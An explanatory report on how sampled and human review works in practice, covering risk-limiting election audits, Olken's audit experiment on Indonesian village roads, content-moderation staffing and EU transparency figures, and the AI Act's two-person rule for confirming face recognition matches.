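Merced County, California, used this method in November 2011 to check the city of Merced's mayoral election. The winner led by 194 votes, with 7,120 ballots cast. The county's voting system could not export its reading of each ballot, so a doctoral student read digital images of the ballots with his own software and found the same winner. The auditors then compared his readings with the paper ballots. With a margin of about 2.7% and a 10% risk limit, they needed 178 perfect matches, but they drew 198 ballots to allow for a minor discrepancy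 or two. All 198 matched, so the audit stopped.

In Georgia's 2020 presidential election, Joe Biden led by 0.3% in the first machine count. *The State of Risk-Limiting Audit Implementation* (Vander Roest, 2023) says a ballot-polling audit would have required more than 1 million of the 5 million ballots, so officials counted them all. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives Biden a lead of 12,284 votes in the hand count. The total number of votes differed from the machine count by about 0.1%, and the margin by about 0.01%. Based on earlier research, officials had expected human error to cause differences of 1% to 1.5%.

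Georgia has since switched to batch comparison, in which people hand-count whole batches and compare the totals with the machine totals. Vander Roest, who works for the election-audit organisation VotingWorks, estimates that this method would have required hand-counting 1,274 of the roughly 13,000 batches in the 2020 race. A race with a 10-point margin and a 5% risk limit requires counting 32 batches whether there are 32 in total or 1,000, so a small town could have to count every ballot.

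Auditing whole batches is also less efficient than auditing individual ballots. Lindeman and Stark note that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as 100 whole precincts. Errors may be concentrated in a few places, so counting another thousand ballots from the same precinct provides little information about the others. In November 2026, Georgia's auditors hand-counted 1,050,204 ballots to check 20 contests, but the ballots came from only 600 batches, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026).

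### Cost, paper and public trust

The direct costs are modest. Maryland's analysts expected risk-limiting audits to cost the state $77,000 in the first year and $51,000 a year from the third. Harford County, which ran a pilot in December 2024, estimated its own costs at up to $9,100. The unpredictable workload is a harder problem for counties, because a close race may require them to find staff and space for a very large count at short notice.

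Small samples also depend on an accurate manifest. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) warns that errors in the listed batch sizes can invalidate the risk limit if they are about as large as the margin. With a 1-point margin, errors of about 1% could be enough. The paper proposes methods that need batch sizes accurate only to within about 10%, which officials could estimate by weighing the ballots.

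A more basic objection is that an audit is only as reliable as the paper ballots it checks. Lindeman and Stark prefer ballots that voters mark by hand, because voters may not check what a machine prints. They add that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. At Georgia's polling places, voters use machines that print their choices, and scanners have counted those votes from a QR code that voters can't read. Hand counters can catch a code that differs from the printed text, but not a wrong name that the machine printed and the voter didn't notice.

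Checking every ballot by software doesn't solve this problem. After its May 2026 primary, Georgia analysed images of all 2,081,900 ballot cards and found 159 discrepancies, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). But if a scanner had saved a false image, the software would have checked the wrong record, while a person examining the paper ballot could have noticed the error.

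The public also has to believe the result. Vander Roest reports that ballot polling was hard to explain, and that Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Rhode Island moved to batch comparison for the 2022 general election. Batch comparison involves more counting, but anyone can see whether two totals match.

Texas met the same difficulty when it began its first statewide risk-limiting audit on 18 November 2026. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to choose ballots from a Senate race that the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points. Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who wrote, "A dice roll is not an audit." He wanted a hand count of the whole race, roughly 10 million votes. With a 5% risk limit, ballot polling could typically confirm a 12-point margin with about 400 ballots. The dice only determine which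 ballots people examine, and they prevent officials from choosing convenient ones. Another critic, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, wanted checks on whether voters were eligible, which a risk-limiting audit can't provide because it tests only the counting.

Adoption has been slow since Colorado became the first state to use risk-limiting audits in 2017. According to the MIT Election Lab, 36 states still required traditional audits in August 2026, and only seven required risk-limiting ones. Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits* counted 16 states that conduct them, presumably including some where they are optional. Maryland replaced its 2% tally in 2025, and its new law requires officials to correct a result the audit shows to be wrong. Georgia's statute, by contrast, does not specify whether audit results are binding, and the 2020 hand count never replaced the original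 figures, according to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*.

### Certain audits on Indonesian village roads

Audits can also prevent errors, if the people being audited fear getting caught. The best-known test is a field experiment by the economist Benjamin Olken, reported in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007). It covered 608 villages in East and Central Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme paid for the roads, typically giving a village about $8,800 for infrastructure, more than its usual annual budget.

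Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told that auditors would definitely come. They learned this after the programme had awarded the money but before they started building. The other 325 faced the usual 4% chance. He assigned whole subdistricts to one group or the other, because officials might otherwise have worried that auditors visiting a neighbouring village would come to theirs too.

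To measure theft, Olken sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads and estimate how much material the builders had used. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He also built test roads to find out how much material disappears in honest construction, so that he would not count normal losses as theft.

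On average, about 24% of the spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about eight percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 28% to 20%. Olken calculated that the savings more than covered the cost of the audits. Officials could have bribed the auditors and stolen just as much, so this result was not guaranteed.

In the villages that expected an audit, project officials gave more of the jobs to their own relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replace one kind of corruption with another when the first becomes riskier.

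Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. One likely reason is that the auditors mostly found procedural faults, such as bad paperwork, and rarely found evidence that could prove theft. Criminal cases were rare. Shame was the more realistic threat, because auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting, and officials found to have stolen often had to return the money publicly.

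Olken also tried getting more villagers to monitor the projects. Invitations raised attendance by about 40% at the meetings where officials accounted for their spending. The invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal interest in checking. They had no clear effect on total losses, because materials made up about three-quarters of the cost and any one villager had little reason to check the quantity of gravel.

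### Deterring people and repairing software

Deterrence depends on the chance of an audit, the chance that it exposes the theft, and the penalty. For someone who weighs only the money, theft pays if

gain > chance of audit × chance that the audit exposes it × penalty

Suppose an audit exposes half of all thefts. For someone who weighs the gain from stealing against the expected penalty, a 4% chance of an audit is a deterrent only if the penalty is more than 50 times the gain. If an audit is certain, the penalty only has to be more than twice the gain. A small random sample can therefore deter people when penalties are heavy, but Indonesian officials rarely faced heavy ones. Olken's experiment compared only 4% and 100% chances of an audit, so we can't tell from it how much a 10% or 20% quota would have achieved.

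Random selection also helps deter tampering. California officials draw the precincts to audit only after the polls close, so anyone planning to rig a machine can't know in advance which precincts to avoid.

The chance of an audit does not change how ordinary software behaves. A program that misreads a form will make the same mistake whether auditors check 1% of its decisions or all of them.

A sample can still help people whose cases are not in it, because software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a benefits system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong because it misreads one type of payslip. A random sample of 1,000 decisions will contain about three of these errors on average, and has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Reviewers who correct only the errors in the sample will help about three people. If someone traces the mistake to the payslips, fixes the program and reruns the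 old decisions, all 300 people will get the right answer, and the fault won't affect future applicants.

Besides meeting the quota, reviewers have to notice the error. If they notice only 60% of errors, the chance of catching this one at least once falls to about 83%. Someone then has to look for the cause and have the authority to change the system. Even then, the sample will often miss rare faults. If a fault affects only ten of the 100,000 decisions, the sample has about a 10% chance of including any of them.

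In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a sample of ballots, and bad results can lead them to recount every ballot. The audit can safely leave some misread ballots uncorrected, because they matter only if they change the winner. In a benefits office, however, every wrong decision may harm someone, so a low error rate in a sample does not help the people whose cases remain wrongly decided.

Audits can deter the companies and agencies that run the software, though not the software itself. A supplier that expects to lose a contract over bad decisions has a reason to test its system before an audit. But if the auditors mostly check procedure, as they did in Java, the supplier can protect itself by keeping its paperwork in order.

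## Headcounts and review targets in content moderation

Social media companies employ thousands of people to check posts that may break their rules, and critics and regulators often judge a company by how many it employs. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to publish the number for each language every six months, though it sets no minimum. The figures allow a rough test of whether more reviewers lead to fewer errors.

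### How moderators work

Software makes most of the decisions. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other unpaid items in the EU, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). The software blocks accounts that post implausibly fast, matches uploads against known violations and uses AI to assess new material. Human moderators work from a queue of posts sent by the software or reported by users. The queue is a form of targeted review because severe, fast-spreading and probably violating posts come first. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that when the company adopted an automation-first approach that year, it accepted that moderators would review fewer minor reports about posts that few people see.

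Many moderators work for outside contractors, which typically set a target for daily reviews or average handling time. A second team rechecks a sample of each moderator's decisions, and the moderator has to keep the share judged correct above a set level.

Meta applies a review quota of 100% to notices of illegal content filed under the DSA, so people check every notice except duplicates. Users filed about 654,000 such notices about Facebook in those six months, and about 19% led Meta to remove or restrict something.

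### How many seconds per post?

Facebook had about 15,000 moderators in 2020, according to VentureBeat, and they reviewed about three million items a day, according to Koetsier's *300,000 Facebook Content Moderation Mistakes Daily, Report Says*. If all of them had worked eight hours every day, they would have had an average of 144 seconds per item. If they worked five days a week and spent six hours a day reviewing, they had about 77 seconds. Watching a ten-minute video in full would then take the time available for about eight items.

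Recent figures are harder to convert into time per post. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026 and removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review. Moderators therefore handled about 6.1 million removals, which gives them nearly half an hour for each on the same assumptions about working hours. They can't have spent that long, because they also review posts they leave up and handle appeals. If one in twenty of the posts they reviewed came down, they had about 85 seconds per post. The headcount is of little use for estimating review time without the number of posts reviewed.

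No platform could have people read every post. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Twitter had about 1,500 moderators in 2020. If a team of that size had divided up the day's tweets, each moderator would have had about a tenth of a second per tweet.

### One wrong call in ten

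Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, admitted in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (November 2018) that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong, as Koetsier reports. Barrett applied that rate to three million reviews a day in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), a report from New York University's Stern School of Business, and arrived at 300,000 mistakes a day. He proposed that Facebook double its moderators to about 30,000 and employ them directly, according to Marketplace's *Can 15,000 moderate the content of 2 billion?* (2020).

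The error rate alone doesn't justify doubling the staff. With the same queue, twice as many moderators would have about 154 seconds per item instead of 77. That helps if they make mistakes because they are rushed, but not if the rules are ambiguous. Facebook could instead use the new staff to review six million items a day. At the same error rate, moderators would make 600,000 mistakes, twice as many as before, but they would also catch more violations by reviewing posts that nobody had looked at.

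Barrett also made a stronger argument for hiring. He wrote that too little moderation in some countries had left hateful posts online and contributed to real-world violence, as quoted in MediaPost's *Social Media Companies Must Revamp Inadequate Content Policies*. The 300,000 figure doesn't reflect this lack of coverage because it counts only mistakes on posts that someone reviewed.

### Error figures in the EU reports

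Under the DSA, platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must also describe their moderators' language skills. Reports used to vary widely in format. New templates took effect in July 2025, and platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines these reports for eight platforms. The table shows what five of them reported about their automated systems. Precision is the share of the software's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that it caught.

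| Platform, second half of 2025 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software can miss nearly half of all violations and still be almost 100% accurate because violations are rare. If ten posts in 10,000 break the rules and the software catches five without a false alarm, it is right about 9,995 posts, or 99.95%. YouTube's figures are so extreme that a system that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate. They may well reflect a reporting problem rather than the software's performance.

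TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% appears to exclude every violation that both its software and its moderators missed. For the same six months, TikTok also said that automation handled 93.8% of all violating content without human review, according to Social Media Today. The identical percentages suggest that TikTok calculated recall using only the violations it eventually found.

The companies' figures also conflict with the database to which they must submit each moderation decision. X reported 388,095 actions in response to notices of illegal content, but Trujillo and colleagues found none of them in the database. YouTube reported that it had acted on users' posts about 30 million times on its own initiative, but the database contained 170,000 such actions.

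### Why reversals on appeal are not error rates

People can appeal when a platform removes their posts, but the share of appeals that succeed does not measure the platform's error rate, as Meta's figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025 show.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored on appeal | Restored, as a share of appeals | Restored, as a share of removals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
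| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
| All reasons | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 786,034 | 35% | 3.3% |

Judged by successful appeals, Facebook was eight times worse at cybersecurity than at hateful conduct. But it restored the same share of removals in both categories, because far fewer people appealed cybersecurity removals. (The percentages are approximate, since some appeals concern removals from an earlier period.)

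The share of removals restored isn't an error rate either. Nobody knows how many of the 21.5 million removals without an appeal were wrong, and the person deciding an appeal can also make a mistake. Meta says that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". Appeals by authors also leave out violating posts that stayed online. Users who had reported posts made 1.94 million complaints about Meta's decisions to leave them up, and Meta then removed about 10% of those posts.

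Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. These bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook in the same period, 295 of them against the company, and Meta implemented the decision in 32% of disputes. They sometimes rule against a platform without seeing the post. If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, one of these bodies may decide for the user by default, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026).

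The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals across all platforms, so appeals have helped many users. For comparison, eight platforms recorded 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025 alone.

### Do languages with more moderators have fewer errors?

Meta publishes the number of reviewers for each official EU language and the share of automated removals on Facebook that it later reversed. The table shows ten of the 24 languages. The reviewers also cover Instagram.

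| Language | Reviewers | Automated removals later reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Czech | 87 | 16.6% |
| Romanian | 84 | 6.0% |
| Bulgarian | 60 | 6.9% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | 6.3% |

Meta tends to reverse more automated removals in languages with more reviewers. Across all 24 languages, the rank correlation is about 0.5, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Large languages have more reviewers, so reviewers per Facebook user is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the correlation for 14 languages spoken mainly in one EU country is about −0.15, which is close to zero. Czech and Bulgarian both have about 13 reviewers per million users, but Meta reversed 16.6% of automated removals in Czech and 6.9% in Bulgarian.

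Reviewers may still be useful. The software made these removals, and a reversal usually requires a user who objects and a reviewer who agrees, so extra reviewers could raise the reversal rate by finding more of the software's mistakes. Irish has a low reversal rate and no dedicated reviewers, which could mean that the software handles Irish well or that nobody corrects its mistakes.

Data on the workload in each language would help, but *Trading nuance for scale?* points out that the DSA does not require platforms to state the language of the posts they moderate. Some content can also be reviewed without knowing a particular language. Meta has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, which it doesn't assign by language.

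Very small teams can't keep a reviewer on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering it takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and Meta has only three Estonian reviewers. Euronews (2024) reported that TikTok had six for Estonian in the first half of 2024 and none for Maltese or Irish.

Companies don't always assign moderators where the work is, either, and a total headcount doesn't show this. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that X had one moderator for Bulgarian, which had about 92,000 tweets a day, and a similar number for Italian, which had 78 times as many tweets, according to The Media Leader. The paper also found that languages with no moderators at X accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in countries where they are official.

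### What more moderators could achieve

The strongest evidence for hiring more moderators comes from Tonneau and colleagues' study of Twitter. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in eight languages. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy, which implies roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets a day. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets, while scams were far more likely to disappear.

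Software could not reliably tell hateful tweets from merely offensive ones, but it ranked tweets well, with about half of the hateful ones among the 3.2% it scored highest. The researchers therefore simulated moderators who reviewed tweets in order of hate score and early engagement (likes, replies and shares). The researchers used engagement to estimate how many people saw a tweet.

With the number of moderators that X reported in 2023, this process would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing figures. About 1,000 moderators could have prevented a large share of the exposure in German, but a similar result in Arabic would have required at least ten times as many. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of X's annual revenue.

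The simulation gives good reason to hire more moderators, provided that software quickly sends them the right posts, but it doesn't show that Twitter would have used them this way. With the reported staffing, the simulated moderators prevented a meaningful share of exposure in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Among real hateful tweets, the researchers found no clear link between language and the chance of removal. The comparison is imperfect because the sample contained few hateful tweets and the staffing figures come from a year later, after Elon Musk had bought the company.

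Germany's Network Enforcement Act allowed fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures to remove illegal content, yet Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in other languages. This may be because the authorities had fined platforms for reporting and procedural failures rather than for leaving illegal posts online.

### Staff cuts at TikTok and new AI at Meta

TikTok cut its EU moderators by 41%, from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 two years later, according to Social Media Today. Errors should rise after such a cut if headcount matters as much as its advocates believe.

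We can't settle this from the published figures. TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in late 2025 were confirmed as correct. At that rate, its software would have wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026. Without a comparable figure from before the cuts, we can't tell whether that is an increase. Worldwide, TikTok restored 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That figure covers a different set of removals and depends on who asks for a review.

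Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter was wrongly removed. Most posts are never at risk of removal, so this percentage could be low even if a large share of removals were mistaken. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Even if the total were only 200 billion, 0.1% would be 200 million wrongful removals, though the actual number may be much lower.

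Meta also found that prevalence (the share of views that go to violating posts) held steady for most kinds of violation in the last quarter of 2025. This is mildly reassuring, but Meta was only beginning to deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement in March 2026, so the figures are too early to show the effect of those systems.

Several other changes at the same time could hide the effect of a switch to AI, or be mistaken for it. A bug briefly more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, apparently because Meta changed its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. Meta also revised some of its rules.

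X is even harder to assess. It reported to the EU database that practically none of its decisions involved automation, but Trujillo and colleagues consider this implausible because X usually acted on the day a post appeared.

### Targets for speed and accuracy

A moderator with a daily target loses time by opening a profile or reading the rest of a conversation, even when the right decision depends on it. An accuracy target is supposed to counteract this, but a small sample is an unreliable measure of accuracy. Suppose a contractor rechecks 50 decisions per moderator each week and demands 95% accuracy, which allows two mistakes. A moderator who is right exactly 95% of the time will fail in 46% of weeks by chance, and one who is right 90% of the time will pass in 11%.

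An accuracy target can also reward moderators for doing nothing. Meta acted on only 19% of notices of illegal content, so a moderator who rejected every notice would have agreed with its decisions about 81% of the time. To find out whether moderators catch violations, the second team has to calculate a separate detection rate for posts that break the rules.

The companies also define a correct decision as one that follows their own rules. Meta estimates its precision by having a second set of reviewers label whether a sample of removed posts violated its policies. This is a reasonable way to test consistency, but it can't show whether a rule is sensible or whether the second reviewer understood a joke. Even the trained annotators in Tonneau and colleagues' study agreed only moderately on borderline cases of hate speech. A moderator can therefore improve their score by learning to predict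 how the second reviewers will label a post.

### Harm to moderators

Some moderators spend their days looking at violence and child abuse, and Barrett found that those employed by contractors often did not get adequate mental health care. Meta says its contracts now require psychological support, including individual and group sessions and a 24-hour service.

Moderators' health is a reason to limit their hours as well as the number of items they review. Under the assumptions above, cutting daily reviewing time at Facebook from six hours to four would reduce the time per item from 77 seconds to 51, unless the company hired 50% more people. Without extra staff or a shorter queue, a cap on hours would protect moderators but make their decisions worse. Automation can spare people some of the worst material, particularly copies of images the company has already identified. But if it also removes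 the easy cases, the remaining queue may be more disturbing and difficult.

### The case for letting AI do more

Platforms argue that AI is faster and, for some violations, more accurate than people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a test in which large language models detected celebrity impersonation better than the company's existing automation and human reviewers. Over the next few years, Meta plans to use less human review where AI does well and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult decisions.

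This is plausible for impersonation, because a platform can often check whether an account belongs to the celebrity. Hate speech depends more on context. When Tonneau and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify tweets without giving it examples, it caught a large share of the hateful ones but also flagged many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, and a platform can give its own models more context than a single tweet. But the result is a good reason to test models on each kind of violation separately before replacing the people who review it.

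Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent panel that reviews its decisions, that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in the early 2020s. Even with 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day, far too many for 15,000 moderators to find by rechecking at random.

People could still measure how often the software is wrong by carefully labelling a few thousand randomly chosen posts. Meta now plans to use AI for part of this work too, starting with its estimates of prevalence. If the models that measure violations miss the same posts as the models that remove them, Meta's figures will leave those posts out.

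## Two people to confirm a face recognition match

The EU's AI Act will require two people to confirm some face recognition matches before anyone acts on them. By contrast, a content moderator usually decides alone, and a colleague rechecks only a sample of the decisions.

### What the Act requires

The rule covers "remote biometric identification", which the Act's *Recital 17* defines as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This would include a camera that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist, but not unlocking a phone with your face. The European Commission also excludes a stadium entrance where people step in front of a camera to get in.

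Under Article 14(5), as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, no one using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police are therefore not automatically exempt, but the exemption is available to the authorities whose mistakes can lead to arrest or deportation.

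The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for biometric and other stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, the best evidence on whether the rule will work comes from experiments. Many of them concern passport checks, which the rule mostly doesn't cover but which involve the same task of deciding whether two images show one person.

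### How well people match strangers' faces

People recognise friends easily, even in bad photos, but are much worse with strangers. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), 30 passport officers in Sydney compared live visitors with photos on a screen, with ten seconds for each. The officers rejected 6% of the genuine photos and accepted 14% of those showing someone else. Real fraud is probably harder to spot, because the study's genuine photos were only a few days old and the experimenters had to choose each false one from just 17 students of the same sex.

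On a standard face-matching test, the passport officers scored 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population. Experience made no difference, although some of them had done the job for more than twenty years. Nearly all had taken a training module on comparing faces feature by feature. Passport officers rarely find out whether they were right, which is one likely reason for the lack of improvement.

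Individual officers differed a great deal. Some made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing gets 50%.

### Two people with a veto

In breast screening, either reader can flag a possible cancer, so the second reader mostly helps to find more of them. Article 14(5) instead requires both checkers to confirm a match, so either can veto it. If they make mistakes independently, the share of false matches that both approve is the square of the share that one checker would approve. The same calculation applies to true matches, so the rule also blocks some of those.

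The table applies this to the Sydney officers, to officers and students who compared two photos in a later test, and to volunteers who judged difficult pairs of photos in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020). The columns for two checkers are calculated.

| Test | False matches approved by one checker | By both, if independent | True matches approved by one checker | By both, if independent |
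| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officers, live person and photo | 14% | 2% | 94% | 88% |
| Officers and students, two photos | 11% | 1% | 71% | 50% |
| Volunteers, difficult photos | 19% | 4% | 70% | 49% |

On these figures, a second checker would stop at least four-fifths of the false matches the first approved. But in the two photo tests, the pair would also reject about half of the true matches. That may be acceptable for a shop looking for known shoplifters, but it's much more serious in a search for a missing child.

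Real pairs of people don't make independent mistakes. In *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) had 113 people judge the same 80 pairs of faces three times, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and then averaged the answers of every possible pair of participants. Accuracy rose from 81.8% for one person to 84.9% for two and 88.5% for three. In a second experiment, with a week between the tests, averaging two people's answers raised accuracy from 80.0% to 84.3%.

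The pairs that show different people matter most for a rule against false matches. In the first experiment, averaging two people's answers gave the right result for 80.0% of these pairs, compared with about 75% for individuals in the same two rounds. Averaging always fails when both people are wrong, so two checkers who could each veto a match would have approved at most 20% of the false matches. If their mistakes had been independent, they would have approved about 6%. The true figure is somewhere between the two and depends on how often both people misjudge the same pairs.

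### Why the algorithm's mistakes are the hardest

Two checkers can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Suppose one false match in five shows a close lookalike, and each checker approves 50% of those but only 5% of the rest. Each checker then approves 14% of all false matches, the same rate as the Sydney officers. Both approve the same false match 5.2% of the time, more than twice the 2% in the table, because their mistakes concentrate on the same faces. If they see only lookalikes, both approve the same false match 25% of the time.

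A face recognition system sends its checkers mostly lookalikes because it searches for similar faces. If the person on camera isn't in the database, the best match is the stranger who looks most like them. A larger database makes a close lookalike more likely. Software that wrongly matches one comparison in a million would produce about ten false matches when searching ten million faces.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people check the matches that such software returns. Passport offices use face recognition to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. For each applicant's photo, the software searched more than a million Australian passport images and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the applicant.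 Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say they weren't in the list.

Passport staff, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day in their jobs, got 48.1% right, and untrained people got 47.6%. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, got 69.1%. They did better because they less often chose the wrong face, the mistake a two-person rule is supposed to prevent.

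In an earlier experiment with lists of ten faces, people made mistakes on only 30% of lists. Ageing explains some of the difference, since the passport photos were often taken many years apart. But it can't explain why people also did so badly on lists that didn't include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute this to the software, which found closer lookalikes in its huge database than earlier researchers had found by hand. They note, as another possible sign of this, that participants did slightly better with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3% right) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), the opposite of what similar studies had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more Caucasian faces from which to pick a convincing lookalike.

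Checkers may also do worse at work than in laboratory tests, because false matches may be much rarer at work and people are more likely to miss a mismatch when mismatches are rare. This low-prevalence effect appeared in an experiment cited by White and colleagues, in which people checking photo ID caught a smaller share of the mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched.

### The pull of the machine's verdict

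Howard and colleagues tested whether people can ignore an answer they have already seen. They showed 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of photos. Some volunteers saw only the photos. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or from another human. Each pair carried the "same" label for half of these volunteers and the "different" label for the other half, regardless of whether the photos showed the same person.

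When the photos showed different people, volunteers called them the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% with a "same" label and 17% with a "different" label. The labels changed how much similarity people required before saying "same" (the criterion in signal detection theory), but did not measurably affect their ability to tell faces apart.

A "same" label increases errors proportionally more when two people have to agree. It raises the share of false matches that one checker approves from 19% to 25%. If both checkers see the label and are otherwise independent, the share that both approve rises from 3.6% (19% squared) to 6.3% (25% squared), an increase of almost three-quarters.

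It also made no difference whether volunteers were told the label came from a computer or a person, although they were more likely to say they distrusted other people's identifications. A second checker who sees that a colleague has approved the match is therefore likely to be influenced in the same way as one who sees the computer's result.

The labels in that experiment were right only half the time, and a system that is usually right may well have a stronger influence. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, told 129 people truthfully that a simulated system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants saw two faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they matched. They then learned the system's answer and could change their own, but they couldn't look at the faces again.

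Seeing the system's verdict raised participants' overall accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's 92.3%. Participants overruled the system on many pairs it had got right. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one on 138 of 774 occasions, mostly when they had not felt sure. Checkers who can look at the photos again might keep their correct answers more often.

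Other experiments point the same way. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) found that people had more trouble overruling a wrong label than judging the same kind of pair with no verdict. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm influenced people more when the faces wore masks. Blurred security footage might have a similar effect, since it also makes faces harder to compare.

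### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after two people had supported a false face recognition match. The software had linked a still from the shop's security video to his old driving-licence photo, and an examiner at the Michigan State Police had passed him on as a lead. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person then picked him out of six photos.

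The second confirmation was weaker than it looked because the software had already searched for someone who resembled the thief, so Williams was likely to stand out in any set of photos, guilty or not. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to stop arresting people on the basis of a face recognition result alone, or of a photo line-up that directly follows one. The line-up restriction addresses this problem, which can't be detected by counting confirmations.

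Wrongful arrests reveal only false matches that the checkers missed. The detection rate can't be calculated from these arrests alone, because it also depends on how many false matches the checkers caught.

### What "separately" would have to mean

The Act doesn't define "separately". Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both checkers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. It also says that the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Nothing in Article 14(5) expressly stops the second checker from seeing the first one's answer, or either of them from seeing the system's match score. An operator could click "confirm", turn the screen towards a colleague and ask for a second click. It is uncertain whether a court would accept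 this as separate verification, but the log would look the same as if both had worked alone.

To get most of the benefit, each checker should record an answer before seeing the other's answer or the match score. That first answer should be final, because Hua's participants often gave up a correct answer once they saw the verdict. These experiments tested verdicts rather than numerical scores, so the case for hiding the score is an inference, based on a high score meaning much the same as the verdict "same".

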